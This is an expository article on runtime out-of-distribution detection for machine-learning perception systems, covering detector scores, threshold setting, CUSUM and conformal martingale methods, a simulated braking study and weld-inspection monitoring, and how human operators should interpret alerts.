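# Real-time out-of-distribution detection and the human operator who reads its alerts

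## What an out-of-distribution alert is and what the operator must decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is running, inputs that differ in a relevant way from the model's training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution. An OOD detector runs beside the model and scores how unfamiliar each input is. It is one kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a model during operation. When the score crosses a set limit, the detector raises an alert. In many systems the alert goes to an operator, such as a driver, a pilot, a radiologist or someone at a remote desk, who has to decide what to do.

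Research on such detectors for neural networks took its present shape about ten years ago, when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple score and a set of standard tests in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Dozens of methods have followed. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that most monitoring studies treat the alert as a simple flag and do not discuss what should happen next.

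### From a foggy frame to a decision

A delivery vehicle might have a forward camera and a neural network that labels whatever is ahead as clear road, vehicle or pedestrian. The network's training images came from dry days and ordinary rain, but one morning the vehicle drives into fog thicker than its designers planned for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists this situation among the causes of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. The correct label for a pedestrian in fog is still "pedestrian". A horse on the road would be a semantic shift, because the network has no label for a horse and cannot label it correctly.

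The fog is also outside the vehicle's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. However, the design domain and the training distribution have different boundaries. A rare traffic sign that appeared in only a handful of training images can be well inside the design domain and still unfamiliar to the network.

The camera records the foggy scene as a frame, a grid of pixel values. The network condenses the frame into a list of numbers, called features, in its second-to-last layer. The last layer turns the features into one number per label, called a logit, and the model outputs the label with the largest logit. The detector computes a score from the logits or the features and compares it with a threshold. If the score is on the wrong side, an alert appears on the operator's screen, and the operator must decide what to do.

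### Why a network can be confident about something strange

A network's confidence is its own number for how likely its output is to be right. Most classifiers compute it with the softmax function, which converts the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(f_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(f_j(x))}$$

A classifier's probabilities must add up to one across the labels it knows, leaving none for "none of these". Its confidence therefore reflects how one known label compares with the others, not how unfamiliar the input is relative to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. If a photograph of a dog has the feature the network uses to distinguish trucks from cars, the network labels the dog a truck with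 high confidence.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks are almost always highly confident on inputs far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the logits follow a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest generally keeps growing, and the largest softmax probability approaches 1.

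Pixels have a maximum brightness, so no camera image can lie arbitrarily far along that line, and the evidence for images has to come from experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network that classified handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits usually scored even higher. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen normal one, was 90%, where 50% is chance. So an operator would be wrong to read "91% confident" as "probably right", but a detector that compares the same number with its usual range can still be useful.

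A network can also have low confidence on ordinary inputs. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains many pictures that show more than one labelled object. Networks reasonably have low confidence on these, since several answers are correct. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence-type scores could separate these pictures from out-of-distribution ones, AUROC was only about 0.6.

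### Three scores and what each one misses

The oldest of the three is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline of 2016:

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

A low value counts as a sign of an OOD input. This method takes almost no computation, but it has both faults just described. It misses unfamiliar inputs on which the network is confident and flags familiar ones that are ambiguous.

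Softmax also throws something away. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of 97.6%, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −3, although every number in the second set is lower. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(f_k(x))$$

The energies of the two sets are about −5.02 and −2.02. Lower energy means a more familiar input, but researchers usually flip the sign and report $-E(x)$ as the "energy score", so that a high score is normal, as with softmax. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) explains the score's theoretical appeal. If we read the classifier's outputs as defining a density over inputs, $p(x) = \exp(-E(x))/Z$ with $Z$ a constant, then inputs with lower energy have higher density.

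That density comes from the classifier, however, and may not match how common a frame is on real roads. Ordinary training does little to determine the energy, because it adjusts the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every logit for an image rises by the same amount. Li and colleagues also object that even a perfect density would not show whether a frame comes from some other source. That depends on how likely the frame is under that source compared with normal data, and nobody can describe the other source in advance.

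The third score leaves the logits aside and measures distance to the training data in feature space. For each label $c$, the designer computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images, along with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the features normally vary around those averages. With $h(x)$ for the features of a new input, the score based on the Mahalanobis distance is

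$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives extra weight to deviations in directions where normal images hardly vary. A frame far from every average gets a strongly negative score. The score misses anything the network never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In their larger tests, dropping irrelevant feature directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required samples of the OOD images the detector was meant to catch, and directions that suited one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

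Engineers train perception networks to give the same answer in poor light and bad weather as in good conditions. The better this training works, the less the outputs change with the weather, and the less evidence an output-based detector has of the change. The absence of an alert in light fog may therefore mean that the network is still working properly, but in thick fog it could mean that the detector has missed a condition it should have flagged.

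Across 14 image models, Li and colleagues found that scores computed from the logits missed over 60% of OOD images on average when the threshold let 95% of normal images pass. They conclude that reusing an ordinary classifier to detect OOD images is misconceived. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) are more hopeful. The best detector in their benchmark depended on the network and on how much the new images differed from the training images, but measurements of the trained network alone could predict a shortlist of good detectors. Simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary misclassifications.

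Under either position, an engineer still has to test the detector on the model it will monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models and found that many performed worse when the model's training recipe departed from the standard one. Results can be worse outside image recognition. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings.

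### Setting the threshold

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for raising an alert as $T(x) \leq \gamma$, where $T(x)$ is the score and $\gamma$ is the threshold. To choose $\gamma$, the designer scores a set of normal frames that were not used in training, say 10,000 of them, and sorts the scores. Setting $\gamma$ just above the 500th lowest score lets 95% of normal frames pass. This procedure needs no abnormal frames, which are often expensive or dangerous to collect.

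Three quantities describe the result:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs on which the detector raises an alert, here 5%.
- Recall is the share of truly abnormal inputs on which it raises an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it falls when abnormal inputs are rare.

Published tables often give "FPR95" instead. As Zhu and colleagues use the term, it is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when 95% of normal inputs pass, so an FPR95 of 60% means a recall of 40%. Readers can easily mistake it for a false-alarm rate.

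A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a set of still photographs, but with a camera that takes 30 frames a second it produces 90 false alerts a minute, even on a clear day with nothing wrong. A threshold that passes 99.9% of normal frames reduces this to 1.8 a minute, or 108 an hour, but it also lets more foggy frames through. Nobody can investigate alerts at either rate. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false positives slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

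To reduce false alerts, designers combine evidence over time before alerting the operator, for example by adding up scores over successive frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alerts tend to come in clusters, and a detector that waits for three low scores in a row prevents fewer of them than it would if errors were independent.

### Glare, a dirty lens and a new camera

Once several frames count together, the course of the scores over time carries information that no single frame has.

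In a one-off drop, confidence falls on one or a few inputs and then recovers. For example, low sun might shine straight into a vehicle's camera for half a second as it turns a corner. Stopping for every flash of glare would make the vehicle useless, so the appropriate response is usually to carry on with care, perhaps ignoring the affected frames, and to note the place if the glare recurs there every morning.

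In continuous deterioration, confidence stays low or keeps falling over many inputs. A common cause is a lens that gathers dirt over days. No single frame looks alarming, and the operator may notice only that alerts are becoming more frequent. If the share of frames below the threshold rises slowly from 5% to 8%, for example, the count goes from 90 alerts a minute to 144. Waiting does not help, because the dirt stays on the lens. Somebody has to schedule maintenance before the network's errors become dangerous, and the vehicle may need to drive more slowly or avoid certain routes until the lens is cleaned.

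A step change is a sudden, lasting deterioration. For example, a technician replaces the camera overnight with a model that renders colours differently, and from the first frame of the morning every score is lower than the day before. The vehicle should stay out of service until someone has checked the new camera and tested the network on its images. The network may work well and only need its threshold reset using fresh normal frames, or it may need retraining. Resetting the threshold without the test would stop the alerts but leave any errors in place.

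Hodge and colleagues call for monitoring over different time-frames for this reason. They contrast the slow growth of plants around an agricultural robot with a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot is working. Glare and a replaced camera can look identical at the first low frame. Telling them apart requires later frames, and a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels ten metres while it collects 30 more.

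### The operator's three judgements

An operator who receives an alert has to judge whether it is real. With a per-frame false-alarm rate of 5%, many alerts come from the extremes of normal variation, so it is sensible to check them against evidence the detector did not use, such as the view through the windscreen or a second sensor. Even when an input really is unfamiliar, the system's output may still be correct. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings are new to it but have no bearing on whether it will hit a chair.

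If the alert is real, the operator must judge whether the condition will pass. This means choosing among the three patterns using knowledge the detector lacks, such as that the sun is low, the lens was last cleaned a month ago, or the workshop fitted a new camera last night.

The operator must still decide whether to override, wait or stop. Overriding means setting the machine's output aside and acting in its place; waiting means letting the system continue while watching it; stopping means bringing it to a safe state. None of these is safe by default. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control back to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Misjudging the cause of an alert adds to the risk. An operator who mistakes the effect of a replaced camera for glare will wait for a problem to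 clear when it won't, while mistaking glare for a broken camera may lead the operator to stop the vehicle in moving traffic. Overriding makes sense only when the operator has better information than the machine, and a remote operator who sees the road through the same camera has their view obscured by the same fog.

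## A braking system that sums evidence over video frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector that adds up evidence over successive camera frames. They tested it on a simulated car with learned emergency braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network uses each frame to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a trained controller sets the brake force from that distance and the car's speed. When the system works as intended, the car stops between one and three metres behind a stationary vehicle.

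The network learned from 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. On test images from the same range, its estimates were off by 0.56 metres on average. Rain in this simulation affects only the images, not tyre grip, so any harm it causes comes from errors in the network's estimates. In one run, the rain rose above 20 after two seconds, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle in front.

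This network outputs a distance, not probabilities across labels, so the detector cannot use a softmax or energy score. It works on the images instead.

### From a frame to a p-value

Its main part is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The encoder turns each frame into 1,024 bell curves and draws a value from each. The decoder turns those values back into an image. The VAE trains on the same images as the distance network, so it rebuilds dry roads and light rain well, but in heavy rain it loses details such as the water on the ground.

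The squared difference between the frame $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ is the nonconformity score, a measure of how strange the frame is:

$$\alpha = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

This number has no natural scale. To give it one, Cai and Koutsoukos collected another 2,040 images under normal conditions, kept them out of training and stored their scores. The p-value of a new frame is the share of these calibration images that score at least as high:

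$$p = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha\}|}{2040}$$

If 102 of the calibration images score as high as the new frame or higher, $p$ is 0.05.

Comparing a new case with held-out data in this way is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that don't assume the data follow a particular distribution. They do assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new frame and the calibration images is equally likely. Under that condition, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a detector that raises an alert whenever $p$ falls below 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. That is still far too high for this camera, which takes 20 frames a second and would trigger about one false alarm every second.

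### From p-values to an alert

The detector therefore pools evidence twice, first within a frame and then over time. For each frame the encoder draws $N$ sets of values instead of one, with $N$ at 5, 10 or 20, and the decoder produces $N$ rebuilt images. Each gets its own p-value, and a formula combines them:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon \, p_{t,k}^{\,\varepsilon - 1} \, d\varepsilon$$

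This is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler bets that p-values will be small. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each p-value multiplies the money by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, which makes the game fair. But ten p-values of 0.01 turn a stake of 1 into almost ten million, while ten of 0.5 shrink it to 0.03. The integral averages over every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

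Since $M_t$ can become enormous, Cai and Koutsoukos use its logarithm. An implementation also needs a minimum p-value, because a frame stranger than all 2,040 calibration images would otherwise get a p-value of zero and make $M_t$ infinite.

The pooling over time uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

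The detector raises an alert when $S_t$ exceeds the alarm level $\tau$. The allowance $\delta$ is the amount of strangeness that counts as normal in one frame, so the sum rises when a frame exceeds it and falls when a frame is below it. The sum cannot drop below zero, which keeps a long quiet drive from pushing it so low that it would hide a later change. In one of the tested settings, $N$ was 10, $\delta$ was 6 and $\tau$ was 156. If the logarithm of $M_t$ stayed at 16, each frame would add 10, and the sum would pass the alarm level with the sixteenth addition, after 0.8 seconds.

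Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, extended the method and corrected their 2020 claim that the $N$ p-values of a normal frame are independent and evenly spread. They are not, because all $N$ rebuilt images come from one frame and do not follow the distribution of the calibration images. A slightly odd frame is likely to produce ten slightly low p-values, which the formula counts as ten separate pieces of evidence. The conformal guarantee therefore does not carry over to the final alerts, and a designer has to find the false-alarm rate by testing. That rate would be high without summing over frames, because the distributions of $M_t$ for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32% when they compared them.

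They also tested a simpler detector based on deep support vector data description (SVDD). An SVDD network learns to map normal images close to a central point, and the distance from that point serves as the nonconformity score. The detector computes only one p-value per frame, so the martingale multiplies the p-values of the last $N$ frames. The detector raises an alert when this product is too large, without a CUSUM step.

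### Results on 200 simulated drives

Each run began at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, about 100 metres from the stopped vehicle. Rain started at 0 to 10 on the scale, began to climb between frames 10 and 30, and rose by 0.1 to 0.5 a frame until a frame between 90 and 110. It stayed within the training range in 108 runs and passed 20 in the other 92. The simulation stopped at the first alert. The table shows some of the results that Cai and Koutsoukos published in 2020. Delay is counted from the frame at which rain passed 20.

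| Detector | $N$ | $\delta$ | $\tau$ | False alarms (108 runs) | Misses (92 runs) | Mean delay (frames) | Median computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.91 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.84 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.65 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 18.46 | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | none | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.78 | 2.2 ms |
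| SVDD | 20 | none | 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.29 | 2.2 ms |

Most delays were a little under a second, during which a car at the starting speed travels about 25 metres. Part of the delay comes from the definition, which counts a frame with rain at 20.1 as out of distribution even though it looks almost the same as one at 19.9. At the steepest slope, the rain takes 18 or 19 frames to rise another nine points.

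About five seconds into one normal run, the car approached a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly. The p-values fell and the martingale rose, but both recovered once the car had passed the sign, and the detector raised no alert.

The false-alarm counts are encouraging but come from little driving. The one normal run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 normal runs total less than 13 minutes, and zero false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of one every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and the 2020 paper describes no separate set of runs for that search, so results might be worse on new drives. When they later chose settings that gave no false alarms, the VAE detector missed at most one of the 92 rainy runs.

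Computing time limits the choice of $N$. A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, but the VAE detector with $N = 20$ needs 75 milliseconds. Faster hardware cut this to 65 milliseconds in 2022, which is still too slow to process every frame. Both papers describe the execution times as much smaller than the interval between frames, but this is true of the SVDD detector and not the VAE detector. An older way to measure strangeness, comparing each frame with its ten nearest training images, took about two seconds.

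In a second experiment, black lines painted on a simulated road misled a different network, one that steers the car directly from camera images. The detector raised an alert in all 105 runs with painted lines, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the images were unusual but the network still drove well enough to avoid a crash. Neither paper reports how many false alarms the detector raised on unpainted roads, so its perfect detection rate is hard to judge.

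The 2022 extension added recordings from real Ford test vehicles. A network learned to predict changes of heading on cloudy freeways, overpasses and bridges, and was then given frames from sunny residential streets. Across 50 normal and 50 unfamiliar 20-second sequences, the VAE detector raised no false alarms in the main comparison and missed at most one unfamiliar sequence. Its detection delay was 11 to 14 frames, fewer than in the simulator, but the camera recorded only seven frames a second, so the delay lasted 1.5 to 1.9 seconds. The weather and type of road changed at once, which makes the change easier to detect than gradually increasing rain.

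An image can also trigger an alert because it is unusual in a place that does not matter. To reduce such alerts, Cai and Koutsoukos used a saliency map, which weights each pixel by its influence on the network's output. This reduced the effect of the speed-limit sign. It also lengthened the delay in the rain, from 18.65 to 23.36 frames in one setting, because the detector gave less weight to light rain that barely affected the distance estimate.

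None of these runs tested whether an alert would have prevented a collision, because the simulation ended when the alert came. In *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues put a neural OOD detector on a small physical robot called a Duckiebot and reported a success rate of 87.5%.

### One bad frame and a slow decline, worked by hand

The behaviour of the sum is easier to follow with a model's confidence in place of the martingale. Suppose that confidence is normally 0.90, the allowance is 0.05 and the alarm level is 0.50. With $c_t$ for the confidence on frame $t$, the rule becomes

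$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + (0.90 - c_t) - 0.05)$$

First, a single frame has a confidence of 0.40, which is 0.50 below normal. With the allowance subtracted, the frame adds 0.45 to the sum. That is below the alarm level, so there is no alert. Each normal frame afterwards subtracts 0.05, so the sum returns to zero after nine of them.

Now let confidence start at 0.90 and fall by 0.01 on every frame. The first five frames stay within the allowance and add nothing. From then on each frame adds a little more than the one before:

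| Frame | Confidence | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The alert comes at frame 15, when confidence is still 0.75.

A fixed cut-off that raises an alert whenever confidence is below 0.50 reacts to the one bad frame, which needed no response, and doesn't detect the decline until frame 41, when confidence reaches 0.49. At 20 frames a second, the sum gives its warning 1.3 seconds earlier. A car at 95 kilometres an hour travels about 34 metres in that time.

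### What the sum costs

Because the system ignores single frames, it takes time to detect a lasting change, and smaller changes take longer. With the same settings, a lasting fall of 0.15 raises an alert on the sixth frame, and a lasting fall of 0.06 raises one on frame 51. A fall of 0.04 never raises an alert, because it is smaller than the allowance. If dirt gathers on a lens over days, the fall it causes could stay under the allowance for most of that time, which is one reason to run separate tests over days and weeks, as hospitals do with their prediction models.

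Raising the allowance makes the detector react less to isolated bad frames, but it also delays or prevents alerts about lasting declines. At $\delta = 0.10$, the single bad frame adds only 0.40, and its effect disappears after four normal frames. The slow decline raises an alert at frame 20 instead of 15, and the detector misses any lasting fall of 0.10 or less.

The alarm level determines how long a disturbance can last before the system alerts the operator. Half a second of low sun gives ten frames at 0.40, and an alarm level of 0.50 triggers the alert on the second of them. To prevent an alert during all ten, the designer would need to raise the alarm level to 4.50. But the system would then not report the slow decline until frame 35, when confidence is down to 0.55, and would lose most of its advantage over the fixed cut-off. No pair of settings suits every kind of glare and every kind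 of decline, so a designer has to decide which disturbances should not trigger an alert and test the settings on recordings of them.

Neighbouring frames look alike, which makes this harder. A road sign in view for half a second gives ten low p-values, and the sum adds all ten even though they have a single cause. In the braking simulation, Cai and Koutsoukos found that the correlation between scores dropped below 0.1 only when frames were more than nine apart, so they chose a window of ten for the SVDD detector. They acknowledge that the p-values within such a window may not be independent, so an alarm level calculated as if they were would be too low.

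The usual practice is to reset the sum to zero after an alert. Cai and Koutsoukos describe this step, but their runs end at the first alert, so the reset is never used. In the hand-worked example, suppose confidence keeps falling after frame 15. The sum starts again from zero, and the next alerts come at frames 20, 23 and 26. If confidence levels off at 0.75 instead, an alert comes every six frames, more than three a second. Each alert looks like a new event, although all of them come from one lasting condition. If confidence recovers only to 0.86, the alerts stop altogether, just as they would after a full recovery.

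So the reset removes the history the operator needs to tell a one-off drop from continuous deterioration. Without the reset, however, the sum could stay above the alarm level well after the camera recovers. If the decline ran to frame 41 and the camera then recovered at once, the sum would stand at 6.66 and would need 124 normal frames, more than six seconds, to fall back to the alarm level. A display could keep the reset and also show the current confidence and the time since the sum last left zero. In the example, the sum was last at zero on frame 5, which is a fair estimate of when the trouble became more than normal variation.

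### Two later detectors

The VAE is the slow part of this method, and in *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried a detector without a neural network. It monitors agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, using the numbers that describe the agent's state, such as positions and speeds. For each number, it computes the mean of the last ten values and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the nine before it. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly-detection algorithm, turns the two statistics into a score, and the detector averages the scores across all the numbers.

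Training DEEDEE, which uses two statistics, took about two seconds, against 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that computes 794. Aljaafari and colleagues describe this as a roughly 600-fold reduction. The accuracy results are more mixed than their summary suggests. In 24 tests where random disturbances persisted from one step to the next, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, and it was higher than DEXTER's in 16 tests and lower in seven. In 20 further tests, with changes to the agent's actions, its body mass or the forces on it, DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in three and lower in 12. A method that learns to predict the next state did far better than DEEDEE on some severe changes to a simulated robot arm, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.72.

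Like the sum, a ten-step mean combines evidence across frames, but only from the last ten. In the hand-worked example, the single bad frame lowers this mean by 0.05, and the slow decline lowers it by 0.055 at frame 10. A limit set between those two values would separate the cases five frames sooner than CUSUM does, but real confidence values fluctuate by more than the 0.005 difference. How well DEEDEE would work as an alerting system is unknown, because Aljaafari and colleagues report AUROCs but no detection delays or false alarm counts. They announce a version with CUSUM, DEEDEE+C, but do not describe or test it.

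One advantage of CUSUM over an arbitrary window is that it has a provable tradeoff between delay and false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies CUSUM to networks that forecast where nearby vehicles will go. Its monitor, DC-MMD, tracks the forecasting error instead of the images. This error is known once the vehicles have moved.

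Forecasting errors vary even when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su found that they switch between a low-error mode in routine traffic and a high-error mode in complicated situations. The probability of switching from one step to the next was 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway and 0.91 in a zone full of pedestrians. A detector that treats every high-error spell as a change would raise alerts all day in the city. DC-MMD therefore takes errors in consecutive pairs, which preserves the pattern of switching, and collects them in blocks of 50. For each block $k$ it computes $D_k$, a statistical distance between the pairs in the block and the pairs seen in normal driving. The rest is the rule from the braking system with new letters:

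$$W_k = \max(0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta)$$

The monitor raises an alert when $W_k$ exceeds a level $b$. For blocks of length $m$, Guo and Su give two bounds, adapted from earlier work on change detection:

$$\text{worst-case mean delay} \leq \frac{m}{g}\left(\frac{b}{g} + \sqrt{d}\right), \qquad g = \sqrt{d} - \sqrt{a}$$

$$\text{mean time to a false alarm} \geq m\,e^{qb}$$

Here $d$ is the amount by which the changed condition's distance from normal exceeds the allowance $\zeta$, $a$ reflects the error of estimating a distribution from a short block, and $q$ is a positive constant. The permitted delay grows roughly in proportion to the alarm level $b$, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with it. Doubling $b$ roughly doubles the permitted delay but squares $e^{qb}$, for example from 1,000 to a million, which is a good trade-off for a designer worried about nuisance alerts.

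The delay bound depends on $d$, which is unknown for a condition that has not yet occurred, so the bound cannot be stated in seconds in advance. It also does not cover changes smaller than the allowance. The bounds also require the allowance to exceed the average distance of normal blocks, because otherwise the sum does not tend to fall in normal conditions. Guo and Su set the allowance at 0.05, which they describe as equal to that average, so there is no margin.

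In tests on three collections of real traffic recordings, DC-MMD reached an AUROC of 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic. The best earlier sequential method, also from Guo and Su, reached 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77. At a comparable false-alarm level, DC-MMD cut the detection delay by 15 to 35%. In one comparison its delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the earlier method and 59.4 for a single-step score.

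These delays are hard to translate into time on the road. Guo and Su compared them at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2" without giving the unit. If the unit is steps, the setting would be useless in a car. The rule as written also reaches a decision only at the end of a 50-step block, which is hard to reconcile with a worst-case delay of 17.5 steps, although Guo and Su mention a sliding-window version that could explain it. The error of a forecast is also known only after the forecast period has passed, and the step counts do not appear to include that wait.

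Guo and Su made the changes artificially, shifting recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre on average and never by more than a metre, to imitate hazards such as snow or a failing sensor. The shifts raised the average forecasting error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres, but the traffic still looked plausible.

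## Weld inspection at Renault: monitoring on three timescales

The camera in the braking simulation films the same road again a twentieth of a second later, so the next frame can make up for a bad one, but on a production line the next photograph shows a different part. On one such line, at a Renault plant that makes rear-axle parts for cars, robots weld metal pieces and several cameras photograph each weld from different angles. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes how a specialised inspector looks at the photographs on a screen and classifies the weld as compliant, not compliant or unknown. Welds classified as unknown get a deeper technical evaluation.

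Nearly all the welds are sound. Renault provided 22,851 weld photographs for Confiance AI's 2025 public competition, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, and only 500 of them, about one in 46, showed a defect. Kaakai and Raffi expect an inspector's attention to fade when almost everything on the screen is fine, although they give no measurements. Renault therefore began developing a model that gives the inspector a preliminary assessment of each weld.

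The competition went further and asked for a model that reduces the number of welds the inspector has to look at. Besides "OK" and "defective", the model should return "unknown" when it is unsure of the class or when the photograph is outside its operating limits, for example because it is too dark. An inspector who sees only "unknown" cannot tell whether the weld is ambiguous and needs a closer look, or the photograph is too dark, which may mean that somebody has to replace a lamp.

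### Present, near past and near future

Kaakai and Raffi, of the French technology company Thales and the research institute SystemX, propose running three monitors beside the model, each over a different timescale. They explain the idea with a toy model whose output should stay within fixed bounds around a straight line. Image brightness, which the competition rules require to be between 60 and 140, is a more concrete example.

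The present-time monitor checks each image by itself. If one has a brightness of 150, the monitor raises an alert immediately.

The near-past monitor searches a window of recent images for patterns that take several cycles to confirm. Kaakai and Raffi's example is an output that starts to oscillate, which may be an early sign of failure. On the weld line, a loose lamp might make the brightness swing between 70 and 130. Every image would pass the present-time check, but the swinging would be abnormal. CUSUM, the running sum in the braking system, also uses the recent past, but it could miss an oscillation because the bright images would largely cancel the dark ones.

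The near-future monitor extends a trend. Kaakai and Raffi do not give a formula, but the simplest forecast would be a straight line. If the latest brightness is $b_t$ and it changes by $s$ per image, the forecast for $h$ images ahead is

$$\hat{b}_{t+h} = b_t + h\,s$$

If a lamp gives a brightness of 80 and fades by 2 per image, the photographs will fall below the limit of 60 in eleven images. The alert can go out while every photograph is still usable, which gives a technician time to act. But brightness also varies from part to part, so a slope estimated from a few images would fluctuate. Using more images makes the estimate steadier but delays the alert.

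A controller combines the model's classification with the monitor's result to produce the final output, which Kaakai and Raffi call the "safe output". A slower offline function collects the data, checks it for drift and adjusts the monitor's settings.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes frequent changes in set-up, materials and process settings, all of which shift the data that a quality model receives. A new material could make good welds look different even in sharp, well-lit photographs, and monitors for brightness and blur would not raise an alert.

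### Is a single error harmless?

Monitoring beyond the present moment matters because a model that keeps failing is riskier than one that fails once. Kaakai and Raffi observe that machine-learning models rarely exceed 99% accuracy, so they usually get at least one prediction in a hundred wrong. In their experience, this rarely causes harm directly, because engineers design industrial systems without single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure alone can cause an accident. They cite aviation safety guidelines as an example. A wrong prediction therefore hurts someone only if something else fails at the same time, and this has more time to happen when the model keeps failing.

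Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that a second safeguard fails on one part in 1,000, independently of the model. A single error then coincides with such a failure with a probability of 0.1%. Over $n$ errors in a row, the probability of at least one coincidence is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is 9.5% for 100 errors and 63% for 1,000.

But the same formula applies to scattered errors. A model that is wrong on 1% of parts makes 100 separate errors over 10,000 parts, and these also carry a risk of 9.5%. So if failures are independent, a run of errors is dangerous only because it adds to the total. A run is worse than scattered errors when one cause affects both safeguards. For example, a fading lamp darkens the photographs for both the model and the inspector, who may then overlook the same defect. Kaakai and Raffi address a related problem with a design rule that the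 monitor and the model should not share a cause of failure that endangers safety.

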